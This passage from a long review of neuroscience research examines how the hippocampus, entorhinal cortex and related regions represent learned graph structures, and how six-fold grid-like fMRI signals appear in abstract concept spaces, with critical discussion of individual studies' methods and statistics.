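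This network predicts only one step ahead and makes no memory errors. Its map is spectral because the network has too few units to store anything else. A spectral signature in the brain could therefore come from compression, and wouldn't by itself support the memory-error model or the successor representation.

In 2017, Schapiro and colleagues proposed a more biological model, called C-HORSE, to resolve a conflict between two things the hippocampus seems to do. To remember where you parked today, you need to keep today's memory separate from yesterday's. To learn which pictures belong together, you need to combine many experiences. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review the model, which divides these jobs between two pathways from the entorhinal cortex:

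- The longer pathway runs through two parts of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus and CA3, before reaching a third, CA1. Only 1–2% of dentate gyrus cells fire at a time, so similar experiences activate largely different cells. Connections change quickly, which allows the pathway to store an episode after a single exposure.
- The direct pathway goes straight from the entorhinal cortex to CA1. More cells are active at once, similar inputs activate overlapping groups of them, and connections change more slowly.

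Suppose the walk shows A then B, and later C then B. The longer pathway stores these as two separate episodes. In the direct pathway, both experiences activate some of the same units because they share picture B, and repeated changes to those units' connections gradually make the representations of A and C more alike. Pictures in one community share many neighbours, so their representations converge. When researchers disabled the longer pathway in the model, the direct pathway could still learn the regularities.

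Studies of people with hippocampal damage are a stronger test of whether the hippocampus is needed. Singh and Schapiro describe two studies in which patients with amnesia performed at or near chance after watching or listening to sequences built from pairs and triplets. One patient with damage specifically to the dentate gyrus did learn such regularities, as the model predicts. But most of these tests came after the sequence had ended, so the amnesic patients may have learned something and then forgotten it. Pairs and triplets also have unequal transition probabilities, unlike the community graph.

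The evidence from CA3 is more mixed. In *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning*, patients with CA3 damage learned a predictable sequence in one experiment, which broadly agrees with the model, but they had difficulty recognising a non-spatial sequence, which fits less well. This isn't decisive evidence against the model, because it was designed to explain how people learn regularities rather than how they recognise them later.

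For community graphs, the main evidence for the direct pathway is that CA1 responded to community structure in the 2016 study, whereas an earlier experiment with simple pairs found effects across more of the hippocampus. This difference is suggestive, but CA1 receives input from both pathways, so its activity doesn't show which pathway supported the learning.

Not every behavioural result has to depend on the hippocampus. Patients with hippocampal damage learn complex sequences of key presses less well than other people but still better than chance, and Singh and Schapiro think the striatum and motor cortex probably play a central role. The slowdown at crossings in key-press experiments could therefore depend partly on regions other than those that produce similar patterns for pictures. Benjamin and colleagues point out that Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons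 that are active together, could capture this kind of structure in many parts of the brain.

### Scanning the pictures out of order

To address the possible influence of the current situation, Pudhiyidath and colleagues in Alison Preston's group at the University of Texas at Austin scanned people while the objects appeared in scrambled order. Their graph had three communities, each with five inner objects and two boundary objects, and every object had six links. A random walk on it crosses between communities about once every 21 steps, half as often as on the 15-node version.

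Participants first watched a sequence of 1,575 objects for about 40 minutes, judging whether each was in its usual orientation. They then continued in the scanner, where five of every seven blocks followed the graph and the other two showed all 21 objects in random order. The researchers used only the random-order blocks to estimate patterns of brain activity, and compared objects only across scanning runs. They analysed data from 37 people.

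Objects from the same community evoked more similar activity patterns in the right anterior hippocampus, the region that the 2016 study identified. This is the best evidence that the hippocampus has learned something about the objects themselves rather than just tracking the current part of the walk. The researchers found no community effect in the inferior frontal gyrus or the medial prefrontal cortex, or in a search of all the grey matter. However, each object appeared only 12 times in the scrambled blocks, so the experiment could have missed weaker effects.

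After the scan, participants did the habitat task, guessing which of two objects lived in the same place as a first object. One of the two always came from the first object's community, so a preference for it would show that participants had applied their knowledge of the sequence to a new kind of decision.

The trials varied in whether the choices were directly linked to the first object, the cue. The table compares people's preferences with the memory-error model's predictions at β = 0.3. The effect sizes are Cohen's *d*, the average preference divided by its standard deviation across people.

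| Cue and choices | Learned probability, same community | Learned probability, other community | People's preference for same community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner cue, only the same-community choice linked | 0.137 | 0.006 | Clear (*d* = 0.65) |
| Boundary cue, both choices linked | 0.125 | 0.065 | None |
| Boundary cue, neither choice linked | 0.079 | 0.019 | Clear (*d* = 0.87) |

The difference between the two probabilities is 0.060 for both kinds of boundary trial. The two differences would match for any β, because on this graph they are equal for walks of every length. The memory-error model and an exact successor representation therefore each predict the same preference on both kinds of trial, however far ahead a person looks. Category labels also predict the same preference on both, because only one choice shares the cue's community.

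People behaved quite differently on the two kinds of trial. Neither account can explain this alone, and neither can a fixed mixture of the two, because both accounts predict equal preferences on both kinds of trial. Pudhiyidath and colleagues got a good fit with a mixture whose weights could differ for each kind of trial. It relied on the successor representation when the cue was linked to at least one choice, and on community membership alone when the cue was linked to neither.

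One plausible interpretation is that people use a remembered transition when they have one and group membership when they don't. The mixture did better than either simple model on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. But it had a separate weight for each of three trial types and could have fitted many other patterns of preference, so the result needs a test on new kinds of trial.

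People with clearer community patterns in the left precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, also showed stronger preferences. The precuneus hadn't shown a reliable community effect across the whole group, so this result is about differences between people. In the hippocampus, the researchers found no relationship between the community effect and overall preference, but the effect was related to preferences on boundary trials where neither choice had a link. The precuneus effect was related to preferences on boundary trials where both choices had one.

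This division of labour is tentative. The 95% intervals for both relationships only just exclude zero, and each person completed only six trials of each boundary type. The researchers had also selected the precuneus because it predicted overall preference, so it is less surprising that it was related to preference on one type of trial. Their interpretation that the precuneus supports decisions based on detailed knowledge of the sequence is also awkward, because they measured only how well it separated communities.

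In another task, participants arranged the objects on a grid according to what seemed to belong together. They placed objects from the same community closer together, and the participants who grouped them most strongly had clearer community patterns in the left perirhinal cortex, a region near the hippocampus that represents complex objects. Preferences in the habitat task were not reliably related to these arrangements. People may therefore have used different knowledge in the two tasks, and a single learned map might not explain both.

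### Visual areas, and areas with the opposite pattern

The experiment by Kakaei and Braun was much longer. Participants saw each of the 15 rotating shapes about 200 times over three days and judged whether each shape they saw was familiar. The walk could not go straight back to the shape it had just left, and 10% of trials showed a new shape that never appeared again.

Of the 27 brain areas that passed every check on delay, 11 also distinguished individual shapes and had more similar patterns within communities. Eight of these were in the ventral occipital, lingual or fusiform cortex, one was in the inferior temporal cortex, and two were in the primary visual cortex, which receives visual information early in processing. Another 12 areas didn't distinguish individual shapes and had *less* similar patterns within communities. Six of these were in the frontal cortex, and the rest were in the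 insula, the putamen and parts of the temporal and parietal cortex. The remaining four areas showed other combinations.

A simple code for boundaries could produce the result in the second group of areas, even if those areas don't actively separate objects from the same community, perhaps to avoid confusing them. Suppose an area's response depends only on whether an object is at the boundary of a community or inside one. Within a community, 6 of the 10 pairs combine a boundary object with an inner object, compared with 12 of the 25 pairs between two communities. Patterns would therefore look less similar within communities than between them.

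This boundary-versus-inner pattern is also an eigenvector of the graph, but it is one of the fast ones, which a spectral map mostly leaves out. Comparing average distances within and between communities can't distinguish an area with this pattern from one that separates every object from its neighbours.

In *Network structure influences the strength of learned neural representations*, Kahn, Szymula and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's visual representations differ between a community graph and a ring lattice with the same number of links per node but no communities. With the community graph, activity in visual areas better predicted which stimulus a person was seeing and had a higher intrinsic dimensionality, meaning that it took more independent patterns to describe.

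The first finding fits the behavioural evidence that community graphs are easier to learn. The second seems to go against a spectral map. In the memory-error model at β = 0.3, the two slow patterns account for 95% of the squared distance on the standard community graph and about 88% on a 15-node ring with four links per node. Distances learned from the community graph should therefore need *fewer* dimensions than those learned from the ring.

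The two ideas can be reconciled because visual areas also represent what each stimulus looks like. If learning the community graph gave each stimulus a stronger pattern of its own, decoding would improve and more dimensions would rise above the noise. Kahn and colleagues' result would then reflect how clearly the brain represents individual items, and we couldn't infer much from it about the distances between them.

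### Where the studies disagree

The experiments differ on where community structure appears, but they also used different orders during the scan:

| Study | Order during the scan | More similar patterns within communities |
|---|---|---|
| Schapiro and colleagues | Hamiltonian walks | Inferior frontal gyrus, parts of the temporal lobe |
| *Statistical learning of temporal community structure in the hippocampus* | Hamiltonian walks | Hippocampus |
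| Pudhiyidath and colleagues | Scrambled | Right anterior hippocampus |
| Kakaei and Braun | Walk without immediate returns | Visual areas |

Pudhiyidath and colleagues suggest that the inferior frontal gyrus may show the effect only when the order is predictable. That would make sense if that region represents the current context, whereas the hippocampus has changed its response to individual objects. But Kakaei and Braun also scanned people during a structured walk and found the opposite effect in several frontal areas, so order alone can't explain the disagreement. They scanned only eight people, and longer training might have changed which regions were involved.

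Longer training may also explain the effects in visual areas. Alternatively, people who expect shapes from the current community may partly activate those shapes' visual patterns in advance. Scanning the same people with scrambled shapes would help distinguish a lasting change in the visual areas from expectation during the walk.

### Groups or a graded map?

The hippocampal results show that the brain groups items by community, but not that it also represents finer distances on the graph. Preston's 21-node graph has the same weakness as the 15-node one. In all but six of its pairs, the two nodes are either linked and in the same community or unlinked and in different communities, so category labels alone could produce the average difference.

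Using scalp EEG, Ezzyat and Clements found that a representation of the neighbouring community emerged 250–450 ms after people saw a boundary picture. This hints at a finer representation than a fixed label for the picture's own community, which wouldn't produce this result. However, people could have produced it without a graded map if they had learned three community labels and also that certain pictures sometimes lead to another community.

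The scrambled scans allow a better test. Each boundary object links to one of the other two communities but not to the third. If the map is graded, a boundary object's fMRI pattern should be more similar to those of the inner objects in the community it links to than to those of the inner objects in the third. The 21-node graph has 30 pairs of each kind, none directly linked, and category labels predict no difference between the two kinds. A positive result would rule out labels alone, but it would not show whether the distances follow the number of links or the slowest patterns.

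## fMRI studies of graph distance

Experiments on community graphs can detect groups of pictures but have trouble detecting finer distances. Garvert and colleagues looked for those distances with an irregular graph that wasn't built from communities. They trained 23 people on a walk through the graph and scanned them the next day while showing them the pictures in random order. Responses in the entorhinal cortex were weaker when the previous picture was close to the current one on the graph.

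The graph had 12 nodes, which were everyday objects selected at random for each participant. On the first day, participants saw 12 blocks of 133 objects, each shown for two seconds. They pressed one of two buttons depending on whether the object was in its normal orientation or mirrored. An object could return only after at least three others had appeared, so the sequence was not quite a random walk, which could step straight back to the previous object.

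In the scanner, participants saw only seven of the objects, which let the researchers test each pair more often. They sometimes had to report whether the last object had carried a small grey patch, and they answered correctly 94% of the time. Afterwards, participants had noticed some things, such as the missing objects, but none reported that the order on the first day had followed any rule, even when asked directly. Such questions can miss a vague hunch, so the knowledge may have been partly conscious.

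### Suppression that fades with distance

In the entorhinal cortex on both sides of the brain, the response to an object rose with the number of links between it and the previous object. Garvert and colleagues also compared only pairs that were not directly linked, and found stronger responses at three links than at two (*p* = 0.03), using voxels chosen with a separate comparison, as described earlier. This test leaves out the linked pairs, which could have produced the overall trend on their own if the brain had stored only which objects could follow each other. Two frontal regions also seemed to respond differently to linked and unlinked pairs, but the researchers found no reliable difference there between two links and three.

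Garvert and colleagues ran several further tests at a single voxel that an earlier experiment on spatial direction had identified. The referees doubted that this was the right place to look. The response there rose with distance overall, but the difference between one link and two was not significant (*p* = 0.11). They therefore repeated the tests across the whole entorhinal cortex and subiculum. In this larger region, the responses for one, two and three links all differed from each other.

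The group map used data from the same borrowed voxel. After multidimensional scaling, distances on the map correlated at 0.65 with the number of links between items (*p* = 0.003). Only 0.28% of the 68,295 possible graphs fitted as well. In the larger region, the correlation was 0.58 (*p* = 0.008). No links crossed on the map, but this is much weaker evidence because the same is true of 13% of the possible graphs.

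### Time and direction

The researchers predicted the entorhinal response from both the number of links between each pair of objects and the average number of objects that had come between them during training, to separate closeness on the graph from closeness in time. The number of links predicted the response, but the average number of objects in between did not.

Timing may still have mattered for learning. An average delay depends heavily on the long stretches when the walk was elsewhere in the graph. The successor representation also measures closeness in time, but it discounts long delays, so they have little influence. Long delays would also have little influence on a memory trace that fades after a few objects.

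Garvert and colleagues also tested whether direction mattered. By chance, each participant had seen some objects follow each other more often in one direction than in the other. The researchers treated a link as shorter the more often the participant had seen it in that direction. They then predicted the response from this directional distance, *D*, and from its average over the two directions, *S*. Writing *R* for the difference *D* − *S*, the model is

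$$aD + bS = (a+b)S + aR$$

The coefficient *a* therefore measures the effect of direction alone. It was slightly negative and not significant (*t* = −1.64), while *b* was positive (*t* = 2.78). If people had simply come to expect one object after another, *a* should have been positive, with the weakest responses in the direction they had seen most often.

This is some evidence that expectation is not the cause of the suppression. However, the total effect of the symmetrical distance is *a* + *b*, so *b* alone overstates it. One-way training would be a much stronger test.

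### Communicability against other distances

Garvert and colleagues then tested communicability, which sums walks of every length between two objects. It predicted suppression on both sides of the brain, with somewhat larger peaks than the number of links had produced (*t* = 5.5 and 5.8, compared with 4.4 and 4.8). The most important comparisons put two or more distances into the same model:

| Data | Distances in the model | Result |
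|---|---|---|
| Entorhinal voxel, 23 people | Number of links, average delay | Links predict (*t* = 3.29), delay does not (*t* = 1.27) |
| Left hippocampal formation, same people | Communicability, Euclidean distance | Communicability still predicts (*t* = 4.72) |
| Reaction times, 26 other people | Communicability, links, Euclidean distance | Only communicability predicts (*t* = 2.77) |

The referees asked for behavioural evidence, but people in the scanner had responded too rarely to provide it, so a new group of 26 people trained in the same way. The next day, they judged the orientation of the seven objects in a balanced random order. They responded faster when the previous object was closer by communicability. Number of links (*t* = −0.40) and Euclidean distance (*t* = −0.85) had no reliable additional effect.

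Every object followed every other equally often, so recency can't explain these reaction times, though it might explain those in the key-press experiments. The effect also lasted overnight, which is hard to explain by short-term priming.

The fMRI analysis tested communicability against Euclidean distance but not against the number of links, so communicability's higher peaks don't show that it fits better than the number of links. The evidence for favoring communicability over the number of links therefore comes mainly from the reaction times of people who were never scanned.

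Euclidean distance here means the straight-line distance between objects in a drawing of the graph where every link has length 1. Participants never saw this drawing. The referees suggested a direct test with a pair of objects that were two links apart but unusually close in the drawing. If the brain stored the drawing, that pair should have shown more suppression than other pairs two links apart. Garvert and colleagues found no significant difference (*p* = 0.12), but with so few pairs they could easily have missed one.

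They conclude that the map isn't Euclidean, which is true only in the narrow sense that it doesn't match this flat drawing. Communicability itself can be written as an overlap between two patterns:

$$(e^{A})_{ij} = \sum_k (e^{A/2})_{ik}\,(e^{A/2})_{jk}$$

If we use each object's row of $e^{A/2}$ as its coordinates, the communicability between two objects is the dot product of their coordinates. The seven objects then have ordinary Euclidean distances in a space of up to seven dimensions. A spectral layout is also Euclidean in this sense, so rejecting the drawing doesn't rule out a spectral map.

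### A small graph with correlated distances

Seven objects form only 21 pairs, and all the distance measures give similar results for most of them. Linked objects are close by any measure, and objects three links apart are far. Comparing communicability with the number of links depends on small differences in communicability among pairs that are the same number of links apart.

Many of those differences reflect how well connected the objects are. Suppose two linked objects have $d_i$ and $d_j$ links. If they aren't part of a loop of three or four objects, the first terms of their communicability are

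$$1 + \frac{d_i + d_j - 1}{6} + \dots$$

These terms give 1.83 for two objects with three links each, and 1.33 for a pair in which one object has one link and the other has two. People had also seen the well-connected objects more often in training. Garvert and colleagues found no brain region whose activity reliably followed how often an object had appeared. In the reaction-time analysis, they subtracted each object's average reaction time, which controls for that object's familiarity. But the familiarity of the previous object could still have affected reaction times.

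The researchers calculated communicability on the seven-object graph, although people had trained on all twelve objects. Two objects connected by several routes through the missing five would therefore seem farther apart than they had been in training. The formula also counts walks that go back and forth along a single link, which the training sequence never did. So communicability at best approximates the expectations people could have formed.

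The successor representation's discount is also a problem. The paper prints it as γ = 0.85λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, *A*, but the sum over walks converges only if γ is less than 1/λ. The eigenvalue λ is at least the average number of links per node, which is 2 for seven nodes and seven links. The discount must therefore be below 0.5, but the printed formula gives at least 1.7, which also breaks the paper's own condition that γ is less than 1.

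The intended value was probably 0.85/λ, with a division sign lost in print. If the analysis used the printed value, the matrix formula would usually still return numbers, but they would no longer be sums over walks. The main results don't depend on this value, because communicability has no discount to set and always converges.

With the probable discount factor, the successor representation has an average walk length of 5.7 steps along the leading pattern. For communicability, the average equals λ, which is between 2 and 2.7 on any connected graph with seven nodes and seven links. Both measures predicted activity in the same areas, so we can learn little from the scans about how many steps ahead the brain's map extends.

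They also don't show whether the slowest patterns dominate the map. Testing that would require comparing a predictor built only from those patterns with both the number of links and full communicability. Twenty-one pairs are probably too few for this, so a larger graph would help.

### One map or several?

Everyday objects are already related in meaning before an experiment begins. A hammer is more like a saw than like a pear, wherever they sit on the graph. Zheng, Hebart and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel cognitive maps for multiple knowledge structures in the hippocampal formation*, reanalysed the 2017 scans to see whether suppression also followed these semantic relations.

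Objects with related meanings suppressed each other's responses more in the hippocampus on both sides, and this effect lay farther back in the hippocampal formation than the effect of the learned graph. Each participant had a different random arrangement of objects, so meaning and graph distance should have been unrelated on average. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the brain keeps parallel maps rather than combining all the relations into one.

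The separate locations of the two effects are less certain than the effects themselves. The original scans had been smoothed, which could make a gradual change from one kind of relation to the other look like two clusters. The difference in location could also come from the age of the knowledge rather than its content, because people learn what objects mean over many years and had learned the graph in about an hour.

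Baram and colleagues asked a similar question about the two 17-object graphs mentioned earlier, which their 23 participants learned over three days. A red or blue background showed which graph applied. Unlike the people in the 2017 experiment, these participants had to use the graphs in the scanner, where they occasionally judged which of two objects was fewer steps from a third.

When the background stayed the same from one object to the next, suppression in the left medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, weakened as the number of links between them increased. The researchers found this by averaging the effects of both graphs, including the one that didn't currently apply (*p* = 0.03 within the entorhinal cortex and subiculum). The result broadly supports the 2017 finding on a larger graph, although it narrowly missed significance in a wider region.

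The irrelevant graph also slightly influenced people's choices and response times. In a second scan between a day and a week later, people judged distances more accurately, but the researchers found no suppression effect for the relevant graph. The change in suppression between scans was not significant, and 22 people may be too few to detect it. Still, we can't treat the strength of suppression as a direct measure of how well someone knows a graph.

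### Structure apart from the objects

A person who has learned one subway system can learn another more quickly, even though none of the stations are the same. This suggests that the brain may store the shape of a graph separately from the objects on it. Baram and colleagues tested this with two graphs of the same shape. For each change in background colour, they measured the distance between the previous object's position on its graph and the current object's position on the other graph. Because the graphs had the same shape, they could compare positions regardless of which objects occupied them.

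Suppression in the medial prefrontal cortex varied with this distance, and the effect survived whole-brain correction (*p* = 0.003). It was stronger in the second scan than in the first. Activity patterns in the same region also came to match the shared structure more closely. However, the researchers chose this region for the second analysis because suppression had grown there, so the two results aren't independent. The delay between scans may have allowed the brain to consolidate what it had learned, as they propose, but participants had also practised during the first scan.

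This method requires graphs of the same shape, so that each position on one corresponds to a position on the other. In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, Shirley Mark and colleagues wanted to compare graphs of different sizes, which have no such correspondence. Each of their 28 participants learned two hexagonal lattices, with 36 and 42 nodes, and two community graphs, with 35 and 42 nodes. The two smaller graphs shared one set of pictures, and the two larger graphs shared another.

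Participants trained for four days. In the scanner, they saw sequences of three neighbouring pictures, which identified the current graph. The order of the sequences was shuffled.

Mark and colleagues compared the graphs with a method called subspace generalisation. It ignores which picture corresponds to which and asks whether the same groups of voxels rise and fall together on both graphs:

1. For each small region of 100 voxels, measure the response of every voxel to each of ten picture sequences from one graph.
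2. Find the principal components of these responses. Each component is a pattern of voxels that vary together, and the first accounts for the most variation.
3. Take the responses to a second graph, from a scanning run that the first step left out. Calculate how much of their variation each of the first graph's components captures.
4. Add up these amounts, starting with the first component, and measure the area under the resulting curve.

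If $P_1$ holds the first graph's components in its columns and $B_2$ holds the responses to the second graph, the amounts in the third step are

$$V_{12} = \mathrm{diag}\left(P_1^\top B_2 B_2^\top P_1\right)$$

Suppose three components capture 70%, 20% and 10% of the variation on the second graph. The running totals are then 70%, 90% and 100%, which average 87%. If the components are unrelated to the second graph, each captures about a third, and the average falls to 67%. With many components, the average for unrelated graphs, which is the area under the curve of running totals, is close to 50%.

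The researchers first tried the method on recordings from mice in two enclosures. Grid cells that fire together in one environment also tend to do so in another, and the method detected this. This was less true of place cells. In simulated scans with realistic noise, the method could detect grid cells only if neighbouring cells fired at similar positions. If cells that fired at different positions were mixed at random within each voxel, their signals mostly cancelled out.

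In people, the result for the lattices was positive in the right entorhinal cortex, where components from one lattice captured more of the variation on a lattice than components from a community graph did (*p* < 0.01). The effect also appeared in a region that Baram, Muller and colleagues (2021) had identified in a reward-learning experiment, reported in *Entorhinal and ventromedial prefrontal cortices abstract and generalize the structure*.

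This comparison includes some cases where both sets of responses came from the same lattice, with the same pictures, in different runs, so part of the effect could come from the pictures. Comparing only the two different lattices would test transfer more directly. Everyone also learned the lattices before the community graphs, so the two lattices shared a stage of training as well as a structure.

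Even if the transfer is real, we don't know which patterns transferred. *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* proposes a model that stores each type of graph as a set of basic patterns that can stretch to fit a new size. On a lattice, slow waves would be natural candidates for these patterns, but a much simpler code could also produce the transfer. Nodes at the border of a lattice have fewer links than nodes in the middle, and a random walk visits them less often. Voxels that responded to this difference would vary together on both lattices, but not on the community graphs, where every node has six links.

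For the community graphs, the researchers found no transfer in the entorhinal cortex. This null result is hard to interpret because the components barely carried over even between runs of the same community graph. The method apparently found too little stable variation to transfer. Mark and colleagues suggest that one reason is that each sequence contained at least two inner pictures, so a region that distinguished only inner from boundary pictures would have responded similarly to every sequence.

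Participants learned the communities, and 26 of the 28 could describe the groups. Mark and colleagues cautiously report a weak sign of transfer between the community graphs in the medial prefrontal cortex. They suspect that this region is more involved when people know about a structure and use it deliberately. This idea would fit the prefrontal map that Baram and colleagues found, and the absence of one in the 2017 experiment, where people were unaware of the graph.

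### Predicting rewards from a map

In *Hippocampal spatio-predictive cognitive maps adaptively guide reward generalization*, Garvert, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested whether a map helps people guess things they haven't seen. 48 people explored a virtual arena containing 12 monsters, each of which appeared only when the person came near. Two days later, participants chose between pairs of monsters to earn points, knowing that a monster's value depended on its location.

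People could have formed two maps of the arena, one based on the straight-line distances between the monsters and the other on the order in which they met them. That order varied a lot between people because some circled the edge while others swept back and forth. The researchers calculated a successor representation from each person's route and used it to estimate how likely one monster was to follow another. They then converted these probabilities into a diffusion distance, which is small when walks from two starting points spread out in similar ways. Like the other averages over walks, it gives most weight to slow patterns.

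To compare the maps, they used a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an unknown reward from known rewards of similar items:

$$\hat{r}_* = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} r$$

Here *r* holds the known rewards, *K* the similarities among those monsters, $k_*$ their similarities to the new monster, and σ² the noise. In three models, the similarities came from the spatial map, the predictive map, or the sum of the two. A fourth model only stored each monster's rewards and didn't generalise.

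| Basis for generalising | Estimated share of participants |
|---|---|
| Both maps | 68% |
| Spatial map | 23% |
| Predictive map | 8% |
| None | 0.5% |

Four of the monsters provided a direct test of generalisation, because each was missing from the choices in one of the two reward conditions. People still rated the more valuable ones higher at the end, and the model with both maps best predicted these ratings too. For monsters whose rewards people had experienced, the model without generalisation fitted best. People seem to have relied on specific memories when they had them and otherwise on the maps. People in the habitat task described earlier may have done something similar with remembered transitions.

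Rewards depended only on location, so the order in which people explored was a distraction. People who gave more weight to the spatial map made smaller errors on the missing monsters (*r* = −0.43). The predictive map still influenced their choices, which suggests that people form such a map even when they have a better one.

The hippocampus represented both maps. As people made more choices, its spatial map became stronger and its predictive map weaker, and their choices also shifted toward the spatial map. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected how much better the spatial map had predicted each outcome. Garvert and colleagues propose that this signal drives the change in the hippocampus, but the scans show only that the two are correlated. Disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex during the task would directly test whether people then keep relying on the wrong map.

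## Six-fold signals in two-dimensional concept spaces

We can treat a bird as a point on a flat surface, with neck length as one coordinate and leg length as the other. When one bird gradually turns into another, the change traces a line in a particular direction across this surface. An abstract graph has no equivalent of that direction, because its links show only which pictures are connected.

Researchers can look for grid cells without recording from them by testing whether fMRI activity varies with direction. If grid cells are active, the fMRI signal might rise and fall six times as the direction of change in a two-dimensional concept space turns through a full circle. Such a hexadirectional signal would suggest that people use grid cells for concepts as well as places. It might also be relevant to theories that treat these cells as eigenvectors of a map.

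### Why activity might repeat every 60 degrees

A grid cell's firing fields, the places where it fires, form a triangular grid, so they line up in rows along three axes. An animal can move along each axis in two directions, which gives six directions spaced 60° apart. Most grid cells in one animal share the same axes.

That alone gives a scanner nothing to detect. If the fields of all the grid cells in a voxel cover the floor evenly, their total activity is the same wherever the animal is and whichever way it moves. Some further property has to make movement along the axes stand out. Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated 1,024 grid cells to compare three candidates:

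- Some grid cells also prefer a direction of movement. If these preferences line up with the axes, total activity is higher along the axes.
- Grid cells may show repetition suppression. A path along an axis crosses the fields of a few cells again and again, while a path between the axes crosses the fields of more cells less often. In one simulated cell, suppression cut the peaks of activity by 24% along an axis and 18% off it.
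- Neighbouring cells may have fields in similar places, so that a whole voxel behaves a little like one grid cell.

Direction-tuned cells produced by far the strongest six-fold signal. It persisted even when only a third of the cells had a preferred direction and the tuning was broad, and it appeared on both straight and winding paths. Repetition suppression produced a signal only on fairly straight paths. Similarity between neighbouring cells produced one mainly when the researchers made the cells far more alike than recordings from rodents suggest, and even then the signal depended on where each path began.

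Bin Khalid and colleagues favour the explanation based on direction-tuned cells but note that the evidence that these cells align with the grid needs confirming. This explanation is also harder to apply to concepts, because a person has no compass heading in a space of birds. It would need cells that prefer a direction of *change*, such as legs growing twice as fast as the neck. Repetition suppression needs no such cells, but the simulated paths were ten grid spacings long. The longest straight line in a four-by-four space of items covers only 4.2 steps, so the firing fields would have to be very close together for a path to span that many spacings.

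### Estimating an angle, then testing it

Nobody knows in advance how a person's grid is oriented, so the researcher estimates the angle from part of the data. For movement in direction θ, the model of the fMRI signal is

$$b_1\cos 6\theta + b_2\sin 6\theta = A\cos\big(6(\theta-\varphi)\big)$$

The two coefficients give the strength, *A*, and the grid angle, φ. If φ is 10°, activity should peak at 10°, 70°, 130° and so on, and dip halfway between.

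*A* can't be negative, so even pure noise will give some strength and some angle. The researcher therefore tests φ on the other half of the data, checking whether activity is higher for movements aligned with it. If φ was fitted to noise, activity for those movements should be higher no more often than it is lower. The test is demanding, because an error of 10° in φ halves the expected effect and an error of 15° removes it. Many experiments use more than half the data to find the angle. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making*, for example, estimated it from three scanning runs and tested it on the fourth.

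The last step is to repeat the analysis with other numbers of peaks, usually four, five, seven and eight. A four-fold signal would be unsurprising in any task with a horizontal and a vertical axis. If six peaks fit the data and the other numbers don't, the signal is less likely to come from a general bias in the method.

Some researchers instead use representational similarity analysis to test whether two movements evoke more similar activity patterns when their directions differ by a multiple of 60° than when the difference is 30° away from such a multiple.

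### Birds, smells and faces

Christian Doeller and colleagues introduced the test in 2010 with people moving through a virtual arena. Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a gridlike code*, applied it to a space of bird shapes. According to *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, participants first learned to associate certain birds with Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing in the same direction for four more, and chose the symbol associated with the resulting bird.

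The six-fold signal appeared in the entorhinal cortex, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex) and several other regions, much as in spatial navigation. Its angle was also stable. Constantinescu's team tested a prefrontal angle from one session on another less than half an hour later, and found the signal consistent across sessions more than a week apart.

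That second step matters because, according to Constantinescu's notes to the published brain maps, the map of six-fold activity in single scans is probably biased, with scores about one standard deviation too high. The team used that map only to choose regions and based its statistical tests on whether the angle carried over from one scan to another.

Bao, Gjorgieva and colleagues (2019), in *Grid-like Neural Representations Support Olfactory Navigation of a Two-Dimensional Odor Space*, used mixtures of banana and pine smells instead of birds. Each smell had six intensities, giving 36 mixtures. After four days of training, 25 people smelled a mixture in the scanner and saw two bars showing how much each component would change. They had six seconds to imagine the result before smelling a second mixture, and then said whether it matched the result they had been asked to imagine.

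Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed a six-fold pattern, and the pattern's angle, estimated from some runs, predicted activity in the run left out (*p* = 0.014, one-tailed). To avoid favouring six peaks, Bao and colleagues also tested a prefrontal location taken from the bird experiment, and found no three-, four- or five-fold effect there. Because the moving bars might have explained the six-fold pattern, the researchers shuffled the bars' positions and labels between trials, so that a direction in smell space didn't correspond to one on the screen. When they analysed the direction of the bars instead, the prefrontal effect disappeared and a four-fold pattern appeared in the primary visual cortex, as one might expect from bars that only move up and down.

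Average activity in the entorhinal cortex showed no six-fold signal, so Bao and colleagues compared patterns of activity across voxels and found that they were more similar for aligned movements. They defined alignment using the grid angle estimated in the prefrontal cortex. If the two regions share one grid, angles estimated separately in each should agree, but they were unrelated across people (*r* = −0.03). Poor signal in the entorhinal cortex could explain the mismatch, though it would also make the positive result harder to trust.

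In both experiments, people could perceive the two dimensions directly. *Inferences on a multidimensional social hierarchy use a grid-like code* (Park, Miller and Boorman, 2021) used dimensions that participants could not perceive directly. Participants learned about 16 entrepreneurs, each with one of four ranks for competence and one of four for popularity. They saw two faces at a time and learned which ranked higher on one dimension. They studied the other dimension on a separate day, and nobody showed them the four-by-four layout or asked them to combine the two dimensions.

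In the scanner, 21 people chose the better business partner for a given entrepreneur. A pair's value was its higher competence rank multiplied by its higher popularity rank, so people had to use both dimensions, and they chose correctly almost 99% of the time. Park and colleagues treated each possible partnership as a line from one face to the other. Activity in the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex varied with the line's direction in a six-fold pattern, which was significantly stronger than any four-, five-, seven- or eight-fold pattern. The six-fold pattern also appeared for pairs that participants were seeing for the first time, and in a second scan about nine days later.

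This is the most persuasive of the early experiments, partly because the order of training can't explain the result. During those two days, faces appeared together only if they differed on the dimension being studied. Two faces that differed by one rank on both dimensions therefore appeared together on both days, while two that differed on only one dimension did so on one day. A learner who only linked faces that appeared together would wrongly place diagonal neighbours closer than side-by-side ones, so participants must have used the outcomes of the comparisons. This differs from learning from walks on fractal images, where the order of the images is the only information available.

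Participants didn't need a flat map, since they could have kept two separate lists of ranks. But the training encouraged them to treat ranks as evenly spaced, and only people who scored above 95% went on to the scanner. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this cutoff may have excluded people with a differently shaped map.

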